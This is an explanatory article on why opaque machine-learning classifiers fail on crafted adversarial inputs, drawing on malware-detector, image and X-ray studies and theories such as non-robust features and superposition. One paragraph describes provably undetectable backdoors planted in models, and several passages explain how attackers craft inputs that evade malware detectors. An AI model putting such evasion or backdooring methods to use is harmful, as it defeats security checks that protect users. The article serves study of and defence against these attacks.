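# Why Opaque Classifiers Fail Unpredictably Under Crafted Inputs, and Why Unexplained Accuracy Gaps Matter

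## What does a classifier's accuracy figure leave out?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Spam filters are classifiers, as are programs that sort medical scans into cancerous and healthy, or files into malicious and benign. Most are now built with machine learning, in which engineers collect examples with known answers and a training procedure adjusts a large set of numbers until the program's answers mostly match. The engineers then measure the classifier's accuracy, which is the share of examples it gets right among those not used in training. This figure is often all an outsider learns about the classifier.

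A classifier with high accuracy can still make strange errors. People can deliberately create or alter an input so that the classifier gets it wrong. Such an input is called an adversarial example, and it may look entirely ordinary to a person. The US standards institute NIST (2025) traces the idea to theoretical work from 1988 and to 2004, when researchers showed that such inputs could defeat simple spam filters. The makers of a classifier often cannot explain why a crafted input worked or predict which others would, partly because of what an accuracy figure measures.

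### A detector of malicious files

*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) provides data on 3,238,315 files and classifiers trained on them. Both the files and their labels come from VirusTotal, a service that scans uploads with about 70 antivirus products. Joyce and colleagues based each label on a new scan at least thirty days after the file first appeared. They labelled a file benign if no product flagged it and malicious if five or more unrelated products did, and they discarded the rest.

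Before classification, software turns each file into 2,568 numbers, called features. A feature is any measurable property of the input that the classifier uses, whether or not a person could name it. Here the features include the file's size, how random its bytes look, which of 76 text patterns it contains, the details of its digital signature and the warnings a standard parser raises when opening it. The training set holds 2,626,000 files from the first 52 weeks of collection, and the test set holds 606,000 files from the next 12 weeks. Splitting by date is stricter than splitting at random because every test file is newer than every training file, as it would be in real use.

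The detector gives each file a score, and its owner picks the threshold above which a file counts as malicious. At the threshold that wrongly flags 1% of benign files, the detector catches 94.48% of the malicious ones. Half of the test files are malicious, so its accuracy is about 96.7%. Accuracy depends on the share of files that are malicious. On a computer where that share is 1%, a program that labeled every file benign would be 99% accurate. The detector misses nearly 17,000 of the 303,000 malicious test files, and the accuracy figure doesn't show which ones.

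### What makes a classifier opaque

The EMBER2024 detector consists of 500 decision trees, which are flowcharts of yes-or-no questions about a file's features. Each tree has up to 64 endpoints, and each endpoint has a number. A file reaches one endpoint in every tree, and its score is the sum of those 500 numbers. Joyce and colleagues released the trained model, so anyone can print all of its questions, of which there are up to 31,500. Each question is easy to read, but no reader could use them to describe the malicious files that the detector will miss.

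A classifier is opaque here if nobody can describe its features in a way that would let them predict its answers, even if its weights (the numbers set during training) are public.

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, an essay on what researchers mean when they call a model interpretable, describes two standards. A model is simulatable if a person could work through every calculation, from input to answer, in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, weight and calculation makes intuitive sense on its own. The file detector is too large to be simulatable, and parts of it are not decomposable, because the software puts some header entries into shared numerical slots that have no plain name. Yet it is not a neural network, the kind of model people usually have in mind when they complain about black boxes. The essay questions this focus on neural networks, because a linear model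 with very many inputs can be harder to follow than a compact neural network, and even a single weight can mislead. For example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has an indicator of old age.

The same essay gives an example of why an owner should care. Suppose the only orange objects in a set of pictures are basketballs. A classifier could then label everything orange as a basketball and still score well on pictures held back from training. An owner who knew the classifier relied on color would expect it to have trouble with a pumpkin, which the score alone gives no reason to expect.

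Even full access to a model's weights may not be enough to reveal a hidden weakness. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser and colleagues considered a dishonest supplier who plants a secret weakness in a model before handing it over. They call the weakness white-box undetectable if no efficient test can tell the altered model from an honestly trained one, even given a complete description of it, and they constructed an example. As *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains, this mathematical result holds even when the inspector also has the training data, but it covers one simple type of model and assumes that a certain cryptographic problem is hard. It also concerns deliberate sabotage, and accidental weaknesses may be easier to find.

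### Four accuracy gaps

An accuracy gap is a difference in accuracy between two sets of inputs, two conditions or two models. A single accuracy figure can hide several of these gaps.

The simplest thing an accuracy figure leaves out is how performance differs between slices, which are groups of inputs that share some property. Joyce and colleagues tested their malware detector separately on each file format, measuring how often it gave a random malicious file a higher score than a random benign one. Over the same test weeks, the detector ranked such pairs in the wrong order 0.17% of the time for 64-bit Windows programs and 2.7% of the time for Android apps, which is sixteen times as often.

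Joyce and colleagues also set aside a "challenge" set of 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus product on VirusTotal had at first missed. The detector did far worse on these files than on the test set by two measures. On the one that weighs catches against false alarms, its score fell from 0.9971 to 0.5722. Part of that drop occurred because this score falls when malicious files are rarer, and the researchers mixed the challenge files with 48 times as many benign ones. On the pair-ordering measure, which the mix doesn't affect, errors rose from 0.3% to 4.6%. Joyce and colleagues trust the first measure more, which is reasonable for an analyst whose files are overwhelmingly benign.

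Microsoft found a wider difference in a system built on language models. *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale*, the company's announcement, reports that the system caught 83% of the malicious files in a public collection of Windows drivers. It caught 26% of the malicious files among nearly 4,000 that Microsoft's other automated tools had failed to classify. The company's project page, *Project Ire*, gives only the 83%.

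Accuracy can also fall between testing and deployment. Kaya, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*, studied detectors that judge a program by what it does when it runs. Researchers normally train and test these detectors in a sandbox, a sealed computer on which malware can do no harm. There, at a 1% false-alarm rate, they catch about 95% of malicious programs. Kaya and colleagues then tested them on recordings that an antivirus company had collected from customers' machines in 2018, and the best of three designs caught about 17%. Training on recordings from real machines raised that to about 49%. The test included only about 400 malicious programs, all of which had already got past the company's earlier defences, so these rates apply to the detector's actual job as the last check in a chain, not to malware at large.

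The gap between ordinary and crafted inputs is different in kind, because crafted inputs depend on the classifier. Somebody has picked or altered them so that it gets them wrong. The challenge files are close to crafted inputs, since many were presumably written to get past antivirus software, but nobody tuned them against the EMBER2024 detector. One suspected cause of the gap is that classifiers rely on non-robust features, which predict the class well in ordinary data but which a small change to the input can reverse.

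Finally, if an opaque model is more accurate than a readable one on the same inputs, the difference measures how much of the opaque model's accuracy depends on something nobody has put into words.

A gap counts as unexplained when the classifier's owner cannot name its cause, very often because nobody has measured the gap. A plausible story is not enough to establish a cause; ideally, changing the supposed cause changes the gap. Kaya and colleagues showed this for part of the gap they studied. They rebuilt the sandbox test so that its mix of programs resembled what reaches the last check in practice, and detection fell from 95% to about 60%, even without data from real machines. They traced some of the remaining gap to malware that detects the sandbox and often stops at once. The detectors had learned to treat very short recordings as malicious, a clue that is absent on real machines.

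The cause of the Android gap is less clear. The detector misorders Android apps 2.7% of the time, but Linux programs and PDF documents only about 1.2% of the time. Missing features don't seem to explain the difference, because the software can fill in only 696 of the 2,568 features for any file that is not a Windows program. Training a detector on Android apps alone cuts their rate to 1.3%, so mixing the formats seems to cause part of the gap, though how it does so remains unexplained.

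### When someone else picks the inputs

Imagine a classifier that is 99% accurate on 98% of its inputs and 40% accurate on the other 2%. Its overall accuracy is the weighted average,

0.98 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.9782,

or 97.8%. That describes what happens when inputs arrive in their usual proportions. A person who sends only inputs from the weak 2% has changed the proportions, and succeeds 60% of the time. With three tries, if the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is about 94%.

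The owner can also improve the average without fixing the weakness that an attacker exploits. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.5% on the 98% of inputs the classifier handles well brings overall accuracy to 98.3% but leaves the attacker's success rate unchanged.

Suppose instead that the owner runs 10,000 random tests and sees no failures. The true error rate p could still be above zero. The chance of n tests without a failure is (1 − p)^n, so the largest p that would produce this result at least 5% of the time solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, taking logarithms gives p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who were reporting operations without complications. For 10,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper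 bound is 3/10,000, or 300 errors per million inputs.

A classifier's accuracy on random tests is a good guide to how it will handle other random inputs, but an attacker's inputs aren't random. If the classifier always fails on a group that makes up one in 100,000 inputs, a test of 10,000 random inputs has about a 90% chance of including none of them. These failures hardly matter in ordinary traffic, but an attacker who finds the group can get past the classifier every time. The owner can test suspect groups separately, but that requires some idea of which groups to suspect.

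### Equal scores, different classifiers

The accuracy figure also doesn't determine which classifier the owner has. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified when it could return many different models that do equally well on held-back data from the same source as the training data. Nothing in the process favors one of these models over the others, so the result depends on accidents such as the random seed, the number that sets the model's starting weights and other chance steps.

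D'Amour and colleagues use an epidemic as their simplest illustration. In a standard model, early case counts grow at a rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. A β of 0.5 with five days and a β of 0.4 with ten days both give 0.3, so early data can't be used to tell them apart. The researchers showed that pairs that fit the early data identically can predict peaks orders of magnitude apart.

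Researchers ran the same experiment on classifiers in several fields. They trained a model repeatedly, changing only small things such as the random seed, and checked that the copies scored alike on the ordinary test. Then they gave the copies three types of stress test: scoring subsets of the data separately, shifting the data in a known way, and altering single inputs to see whether the answer changed when it should not. In one case, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on the ImageNet picture collection. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, some twenty times as large. A copy's rank on the ordinary test was little or no help in predicting its rank on the pixelated one.

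All 50 copies did badly on pixelated pictures, and this shared drop in accuracy is much larger than the differences among the copies. Underspecification accounts for the differences. They also vary a good deal in size from test to test. On photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings, the spread in the copies' accuracy was only about twice that on the ordinary test. The medical evidence is only suggestive. Ten copies of an eye-disease classifier diverged more on pictures from a type of camera absent from training, but there were only 287 such pictures. Ten copies of a skin-condition classifier differed in accuracy by skin type, but chance could explain the differences for most types.

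Similar instability occurs in security software. *An Empirical Study of Deep Learning Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2022) trained classifiers to look for security flaws in program code, using three seeds for each. On average, 34.9% of the test inputs got different answers depending on the seed, while overall scores mostly stayed within about 6% of their mean. A small difference between two models may therefore be luck. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) used simulations to show how much more evidence medical imaging researchers need, because of variation between seeds, before they call one model better than another.

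A classifier's accuracy figure can leave out how vulnerable it is to crafted inputs. D'Amour and colleagues showed this in theory, using a simple network that they could analyse exactly. They compared two copies with different random weights and the same test error, and could find a small shift in the inputs that tripled one copy's error and barely affected the other's. Which shift did the damage depended on the random weights and could not be inferred from the test error. Real classifiers probably differ less in their weaknesses, since an input crafted against one model often fools another, which researchers call transfer.

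### What the attacker knows and may do

Whether a weakness matters depends on who is looking for it, so security researchers begin with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, may change and may try. NIST sorts attacks on classifiers by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be to disrupt the service, extract private information or force wrong answers, which is the purpose of crafted inputs. An attacker using crafted inputs controls the input but not the training, and can usually change the input only within limits. For example, an altered picture may have to look unchanged to a person, and an altered malicious file has to keep working.

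In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its weights and training data. In a black-box attack, they know little or nothing about it, though they may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical and justifies the white-box assumption mainly as a way to test against the worst case. Many real attacks fall between the two. For example, an attacker might know which features a malware detector uses but not its weights. A report of accuracy under attack should state how many tries the attacker had as well as what they knew. Someone with a copy of the released EMBER2024 model can privately test as many files as they like, while someone probing a commercial product has to send files to the vendor, who may notice.

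For many kinds of model, an attacker who has the weights can calculate how changing the input will change the score. This calculation requires no understanding of the features, and having the weights doesn't give the attacker a better understanding of what they mean than the owner has. According to NIST, two research groups independently discovered this method in 2013 and used it to craft inputs against both linear models and neural networks.

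## What does an opaque classifier rely on when it is right?

Training does not check why a classifier gives an answer, so the classifier can come to rely on any feature that helps predict the class in the training data, including features that its owner would reject or that nobody has noticed. This matters for security because an attacker who controls the input may be able to alter those features.

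### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the class in the collected data but has no lasting connection with it. In 2020, research groups published many classifiers that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; final version in Nature Machine Intelligence, 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee investigated what such classifiers were using. The developers had mostly released instructions for building their models instead of the models themselves. The team rebuilt a representative design and trained hundreds of versions of it, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*.

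In the usual training data, the X-rays without COVID-19 came from a collection of 112,120 images from one American hospital, while those with COVID-19 came from a collection of 408 images that volunteers had gathered from scientific papers and websites. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis, even if it had nothing to do with the disease.

The rebuilt models did well on held-back X-rays from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia, Spain. DeGrave and colleagues checked some less worrying explanations for the drop. Simpler models, which might be less prone to pick up quirks of the data, did no better. The drop also remained when the researchers counted an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it. They checked this because the Spanish patients were diagnosed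 by laboratory tests and might have had less visible disease.

To find the shortcuts, the researchers made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the model's score. Some maps highlighted the lungs, while others highlighted the corners of the image or the letters that hospital staff place on an X-ray to mark the patient's left or right side. These letters differed in style between the two sources.

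A saliency map only suggests what a model relies on, so the researchers tested it by editing images. They swapped the letters between one positive and one negative X-ray. The negative image's score rose by 13.85 in log odds, which multiplies the model's odds of COVID-19 by about a million. The positive image's score fell by 5.63, which divides the odds by about 280. Almost none of 1,000 random swaps of same-sized patches had as large an effect. In another negative X-ray, moving the shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to be in positive images, raised the odds about 700-fold. These figures show that a shortcut can move a score a long way, but they come from single images and don't show the typical effect. An X-ray with a swapped letter is already a crafted input, even though making it requires no mathematics.

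An owner who knows which shortcut a classifier uses can foresee many of its failures. A classifier that depends on the style of a letter will have trouble at any hospital that uses another style. Finding the shortcut is harder, and testing at a new hospital reveals only the shortcuts that stop working there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction from which the X-ray was taken about as well at new hospitals as at the original ones. If men are more likely than women to test positive at both hospitals, a classifier can use sex as a clue and still perform well at the new one. The researchers concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of COVID-19.

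Better data collection helps, but it doesn't guarantee that a model will avoid shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues trained models on X-rays that all came from the Valencia region, and these models also did much worse on outside data. A later study, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, checked several COVID-19 collections for specific shortcuts. It found that image sharpness and contrast predicted the diagnosis in a collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three curated by medical professionals. Finding none of the tested shortcuts in a collection doesn't rule out others.

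### Features that are useful but easy to reverse

Shortcuts often fail on data from a new source, but non-robust features keep working on new data and fail only when somebody interferes with them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that non-robust features are a major reason crafted inputs fool classifiers. They proposed that the classifier is responding to real patterns that people can't see. Many researchers had treated crafted inputs as oddities caused by too little training data or by the strange geometry of inputs with thousands of dimensions.

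Their definitions use a problem with two classes, written y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an input x into a number, scaled so that its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. A feature is "ρ-useful", for some ρ above zero, if

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ,

where E means the average over the data. In other words, the feature tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. A feature is "γ-robustly useful", for some γ above zero, if

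E[ min y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ,

where δ is a change to the input and the minimum covers every change that the attacker may make. This average assumes that the attacker makes the most damaging allowed change to each input. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition with ρ clearly above zero, but fails the second for every γ, even γ = 0.

For example, suppose y · f(x) averages 0.5 and the attacker can always shift the feature by 0.8 in either direction. The worst-case average is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, so under attack the feature points to the wrong class. If the attacker could shift it by only 0.1, the worst-case average would be 0.4 and the feature would be robust. Whether a feature counts as robust depends on which changes are allowed, and people usually allow only changes too small for a person to notice. Ordinary training uses any feature that predicts the label, whether or not it is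 robust.

### Learning from pictures that look mislabelled

Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes. They took a training picture, say of a dog, and chose a different class, say cat. They then calculated a small change to the picture that made an ordinary trained classifier classify it as a cat, though a person would still see a dog. They labelled the altered picture "cat" and did the same for the rest of the training set.

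Next, they trained a new classifier from scratch on these pictures, which would look mislabeled to a person, and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels. If the small changes were meaningless noise, the new classifier should have learned nothing useful about real cats and scored around 10%, the rate for guessing among ten classes.

The researchers chose the target classes in two ways. In one version they picked them at random, so the visible content of a picture was almost unrelated to its label. In the other they used a fixed permutation that gave every class a new label, so that every dog was labeled a cat, for example. On the ordinary test, the new classifier scored 63.3% with random targets and 43.7% with the permutation, compared with 95.3% for a classifier trained normally. On a simplified form of ImageNet, the random version scored 87.9% and the permutation 64.4%, compared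 with 96.6% for normal training.

The permutation result is stronger evidence than the random-target result, even though its scores are lower. With random targets, the small changes may add faint visible features of the target class, and Ilyas and colleagues cite an analysis by Gabriel Goh that found a little of this leakage. With the permutation, the visible content predicted the training labels very well but predicted the wrong labels on the test. A classifier that learned only "things that look like dogs are called cats" would get almost every real dog wrong, so one that scored 43.7% must have learned a good deal from the small changes.

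So the changes that fool a classifier can contain real evidence about the target class, and the non-robust features that make a classifier easy to attack can also help make it accurate. The experiment doesn't show how much of an ordinary classifier's accuracy comes from these features, because the 43.7% measures accuracy when a classifier has little else to use.

This also explains why an ordinary test can miss the weakness. Non-robust features help the classifier label the test pictures correctly, so they raise its score, and they would do the same on more pictures of the same kind. An owner can discover the weakness by attacking the classifier, but the attack doesn't produce a description of the features in words.

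### Why an attack on one model fools another

Attackers often don't have the model they want to fool, so transfer from one model to another matters a great deal in practice. Transfer is unsurprising if, as Ilyas and colleagues argue, non-robust features are patterns in the data rather than properties of one network's weights. Two models trained on similar data are then likely to learn many of the same features, and a change that reverses a shared feature will affect both models.

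To check this, they trained five other network designs on the relabelled pictures they had made with a ResNet-50. The designs that learned more from these pictures, as measured by accuracy on the ordinary test, were also fooled more often by attacks built against the ResNet-50. Shared features would produce this pattern, but five designs are a small sample and the result is a correlation.

Ilyas and colleagues also concluded that as long as models rely on non-robust features, explanations can't be both faithful to the model and meaningful to people. Suppose a classifier labels a picture "cat" partly because of the ears and partly because of a faint pattern that no person can see. An explanation that highlights only the ears makes sense to people but leaves out some of what produced the answer. A complete explanation would include the pattern, which would mean nothing to the reader. In their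 view, this has to be fixed during training, by steering the model toward features people can recognise.

This conclusion is an argument, not an experimental result. It assumes that the features will stay incomprehensible, and somebody might yet find a good way to describe them. For now, a classifier's owner can predict that small changes will fool it, and that many of the same changes will fool a competitor's classifier trained on similar data, but can't use an explanation based on ears and whiskers to work out which changes those will be.

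### Do the features depend on the training method?

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues questioned whether non-robust features should count as useful. Ilyas and colleagues had judged usefulness only by supervised learning, in which a network trains on labelled examples. Li and colleagues added three methods that train a network without labels. In contrastive learning, the network learns to match two altered copies of the same picture. In masked image modelling, it fills in hidden patches, and in diffusion, it removes random noise.

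They built one version of CIFAR-10 meant to hold only robust features and another meant to hold only non-robust ones. They trained a network on each version with each training method, added a simple classifier on top, and divided its accuracy by the accuracy that the same method reached with normal pictures. This ratio was at least 0.791 for the robust features under every method, but it fell to 0.307 for the non-robust features under the worst method. Guessing would give a ratio a little over 0.1, so the non-robust features were weak there but perhaps not worthless. Ilyas and colleagues had reported almost equal accuracy for the two kinds of feature, 85.4% and 82.3%, but only for supervised learning.

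Attacks followed the same pattern. An input crafted against one supervised network usually fooled supervised networks of other designs, but it seldom fooled a network trained by another method, even one with the same design. Li and colleagues describe non-robust features as shortcuts specific to one training method.

The two groups disagree less than their titles suggest, because they set different standards for a useful feature. Ilyas and colleagues call a feature useful if it predicts the label, and the relabelling experiment shows that non-robust features do. Li and colleagues also require the feature to help a network that learned about pictures in some other way, and a pattern can predict the label without doing this. Their result does narrow the explanation of why attacks transfer between models. Similar data is not enough to make two models share weaknesses, since the way they were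 trained also matters. An owner whose classifier learned from labelled examples, as most do, should still expect attacks built on similar classifiers to work against it.

### Bugs that belong to one model

Some crafted inputs don't seem to use predictive features at all. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for this possibility, noting that Preetum Nakkiran had constructed examples. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) call these inputs "adversarial bugs", describe them as blind spots in one particular set of weights, and set out to measure how common they are.

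Their test uses an ensemble, a group of models whose outputs are averaged. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and attacked it. They also trained four more copies that differed only in the random seed, and showed these copies each picture before and after the attack. If the change altered a real feature of the data, the other copies should respond to it as well. If it exploited a quirk of the attacked model, they should barely react. The score for each attack is

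(change in the ensemble's output) / (usual difference in its output between pictures of the two classes).

Both quantities are measured with the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard way to compare two sets of probabilities. A score near 0 points to a bug, while a score near 1 means that the altered picture changes the ensemble's output as much as a real picture of the target class would.

The results depended heavily on how much the attacker could change each color value. In the table below, this limit is on a scale from 0 to 255, and attacks that score below 0.10 count as likely bugs.

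| Largest change allowed | Accuracy under attack | Likely bugs among successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| 3 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 8 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

When the attacker could make only tiny changes, most successful attacks were likely bugs. When larger changes were allowed, almost all successful attacks used features that the other copies shared. These proportions depend on the cutoff. At the smallest limit, only 23.1% of successful attacks scored below 0.01. With either cutoff, the proportion of likely bugs fell as the limit increased.

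The test could be circular because it assumes that an attack that affects other copies must be using real features. Crawford and colleagues checked this assumption with the relabelling experiment. Their repeat of it gave 62.0% for random targets and 33.4% for a fixed permutation, somewhat below the original scores. They then built new training sets from attacks designed not to affect the other copies. Classifiers trained on these sets scored 11.3% and 7.8%, about the same as guessing, which suggests that the attacks that failed to transfer contained almost no usable information about the real classes.

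Small edits to the picture, such as flipping, cropping or slightly rotating it, also affected the two kinds of attack differently. Ordinary attacks still produced the target class 95.1% of the time. Attacks designed not to transfer did so only 3.9% of the time, and in 85.7% of cases the model went back to the original class. The researchers ran this test to learn what the attacks were using, not to evaluate a defence, so it doesn't show what would happen if an attacker expected the edits.

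Another result suggests that bugs and non-robust features are separate weaknesses. Sharpness-aware minimization is a training method that looks for weights whose errors stay low when the weights change slightly. At the smallest attack limit, it cut the share of likely bugs from 64.3% to 27.8%, but the average change an attacker needed to manipulate the data's features stayed the same. Crawford and colleagues think bugs and feature-based attacks probably lie on a spectrum, and warn that the test could fail for models whose behavior varies a lot between training runs.

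Bugs are especially hard to foresee. Studying the training data won't reveal them, because they aren't patterns in the data, and neither will attacking an otherwise identical model trained with a different seed. The owner has to search the exact model in use. Retraining with a new seed should remove many of the old bugs, but the new model would presumably have its own.

Crawford and colleagues also revisited another experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, who had rebuilt the training pictures to keep only the features used by a classifier made robust through adversarial training, which is training on crafted inputs. A new classifier trained in the ordinary way on the rebuilt pictures resisted some attacks. Ilyas and colleagues took this as evidence that vulnerability comes from the data and isn't an unavoidable result of ordinary training.

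That evidence now looks weaker. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment with changes of up to 3 on the color scale, the classifier trained on rebuilt pictures kept 42.2% accuracy, compared with 3.7% for a normal one and 83.2% for the adversarially trained one. With changes of up to 8, it kept only 2.0%, while the adversarially trained classifier kept 61.6%. Most of the successful attacks used features that the other copies shared, rather than bugs, so non-robust features had apparently come back even though the pictures were meant to exclude them. Li and colleagues also found limited robustness in such classifiers under a stronger set of attacks, and concluded that the data can't be the only source of the problem.

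### Too many features for the space

Another explanation concerns how a network stores its features. Each layer turns the input into a list of numbers, and researchers often treat a feature as a direction in the space those numbers define. A layer with 512 numbers has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, so if the network needs more features than that, some directions must overlap. Storing more features than a layer has dimensions is called superposition, and it is probably common. For example, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* that ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, computes scores for 1,000 classes from just 512 numbers.

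A small example shows how this can go wrong. Imagine a layer with two numbers, which define a flat plane, and five features, A to E. Draw each feature as an arrow of length 1 from the center, spaced evenly in a circle, so that neighbors are 72 degrees apart. To read how strongly a feature is present, the network measures how far the layer's state extends along that feature's arrow. In general, the reading for feature j is

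a_j + Σ a_i (v_j · v_i),

where a_j is the true strength of feature j, v_j is its arrow, and the sum covers all the other features. The sum is called interference. It would be zero if all the arrows were at right angles.

If only A is present, at strength 1, its reading is 1. Its neighbors B and E each read 0.31 although neither is present, but the network can learn to ignore readings that small. If instead B and E are both present at strength 1 and A is absent, their arrows add up to an arrow that points exactly along A. The absent feature A then has the strongest reading, 0.62, while B and E read only 0.19 each.

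If B and E almost never occur together in ordinary data, this mistake will hardly affect the test score, but an attacker can create the combination on purpose. In a larger network, each overlap may be tiny, but there are many more of them. For example, if 100 features each overlap with a target by 0.05, raising each one by 0.2 adds 100 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 1 to the target's reading.

Elhage and colleagues proposed this link in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a study of very small networks whose features the researchers knew in advance. As superposition formed, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable to attack, and vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension.

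### Testing superposition as a cause

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) extended this work with a stronger attack on networks that had to store 100 features in 20 numbers. The researchers controlled the amount of superposition by changing how often each feature appeared, since features that seldom occur together can share space with less interference. Vulnerability generally rose with superposition, with one clear dip when the networks arranged their features in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. To test the reverse effect, they gave the networks adversarial training, which reduced superposition.

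Gorton and Lewis couldn't control superposition directly in a full-size network, so they compared versions of ResNet-18 that had gone through different amounts of adversarial training on ImageNet. For each version they trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a few active features from a large dictionary. The activity of the more robust versions was easier to rewrite accurately, which they took as a sign of less superposition. This evidence is indirect, and because the experiment varied robustness rather than superposition, it doesn't show that reducing superposition would make a real classifier safer.

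Gorton and Lewis also think superposition could explain much of what other researchers have observed. Crafted changes may look like noise because they nudge many unrelated features that overlap with the target. The relabelling experiment may work because those changes still contain pieces of useful features. Gorton and Lewis didn't test these explanations directly, and the relabelling results fit Ilyas and colleagues' account equally well.

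Stevinson and colleagues made more precise predictions using a task they designed, in which each input contains some amount of evidence for each class and the right answer is the class with the most. The network has to pass this evidence through a layer with fewer numbers than classes. Because the right answer comes from a simple sum, the researchers could recalculate it after any change. They counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer but not the right answer.

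For this network they proved that the most efficient way to move the answer from class j to class k is to change the evidence for each class i in proportion to

v_i · (v_k − v_j),

assuming that the network reads each class along the same arrow it uses to store it, as was roughly true in their tests. In the five-arrow example, the best way to change an answer from C to A is to raise A and lower C, as one would expect. But the attack should also raise E and lower D, each by about 62% as much, and leave B alone. Someone who didn't know the arrangement would have no reason to expect E and D to matter.

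The researchers then ran a standard attack, which improves a change step by step without being given this formula, and compared the results with the prediction. The cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions match and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.97 for six classes stored in two numbers and 0.92 for 90 classes stored in 30. When the layer had as many numbers as classes, so that the arrows could all be at right angles, all 1,000 attack attempts failed.

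They also used the same task to study transfer. When the evidence for each class appeared independently in the training data, networks with different seeds arranged their arrows differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the evidence came in linked pairs, 33% did. When all the classes were linked in a fixed circular pattern, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred. This fits well with Ilyas and colleagues' view that transfer comes from the data. It also adds a mechanism, in which patterns in the data shape how a network packs its features, and networks that pack them alike share weaknesses.

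The evidence from real pictures is more mixed. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, a common type of image classifier, with a narrow layer just before the final answer. One attack that changed the classifier's answer from truck to car also lowered the score for horse and raised the score for ship, as the arrangement of the arrows predicted. They measured how well the arrangement predicted these side effects across many attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers. When the narrow layer had two numbers, the correlation was 0.89, but the classifier got only 58.7% of ordinary pictures right. With ten numbers, one for each class, accuracy was 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16.

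Increasing weight decay, a common setting that keeps a network's weights small, can create the same effect without a narrow layer. When the researchers trained classifiers this way, the network effectively used 29 dimensions at the lightest setting, and the correlation was 0.14. At the heaviest, it used six and the correlation was 0.79. These results concern only the last layer, so overlap deeper in the network could matter more than they suggest. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability, but not that it is necessary.

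### A result that doesn't fit

If superposition were the main cause of vulnerability, making a network more robust should reduce it. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested this and found that it can go either way. They used a sparse autoencoder to find each feature's share of a layer's total activity, p_i, and calculated the effective number of features as

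F = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i).

Five equally active features give F = 5. If one of the five accounts for nearly all the activity, F is close to 1. Dividing F by the number of neurons in the layer gives the amount of superposition, which is 2.5 for five equally active features in two neurons.

Adversarial training raised the effective number of features by up to 100% on simple two-class tasks and cut it by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. Larger networks tended to gain features and smaller ones to lose them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the number fell by up to half in the early layers and rose as much as fourfold in the later ones. Bereska and colleagues suggest that networks with spare capacity become robust by adding features, while networks short of capacity have to drop some. They don't claim to have established how superposition and robustness are causally related, and some of their results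 didn't fit the pattern.

This shows that less superposition does not always come with more robustness. It conflicts less with Gorton and Lewis's ResNet-18 result than it first appears to. They used ImageNet, which has far more classes than CIFAR-10, and the pattern Bereska and colleagues found suggests that harder tasks push networks toward fewer features. The two studies also used different measures, both of which depend on how well a sparse autoencoder finds the features.

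Counting features may also be the wrong test. Stevinson and colleagues argue that an attack depends on which features overlap and by how much, so a network could store more features and still be safer if it arranged them well. Gorton and Lewis found hints of this in small networks, where adversarially trained models were often more robust than their amount of superposition would suggest. The most direct test would be to change only the superposition in a full-size classifier, but nobody has done this yet.

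If superposition turns out to be a major cause, we would have a better chance of foreseeing failures than if the other explanations were right. In the small networks, anyone who knew the arrows could work out the best attack before running it, including which seemingly unrelated features it would change. In the last layer of a real classifier, the arrows for each class are the model's weights, so an owner can already look for classes that overlap. Earlier layers don't come with a list of features, so the owner would have to discover them before predicting how they interfere.

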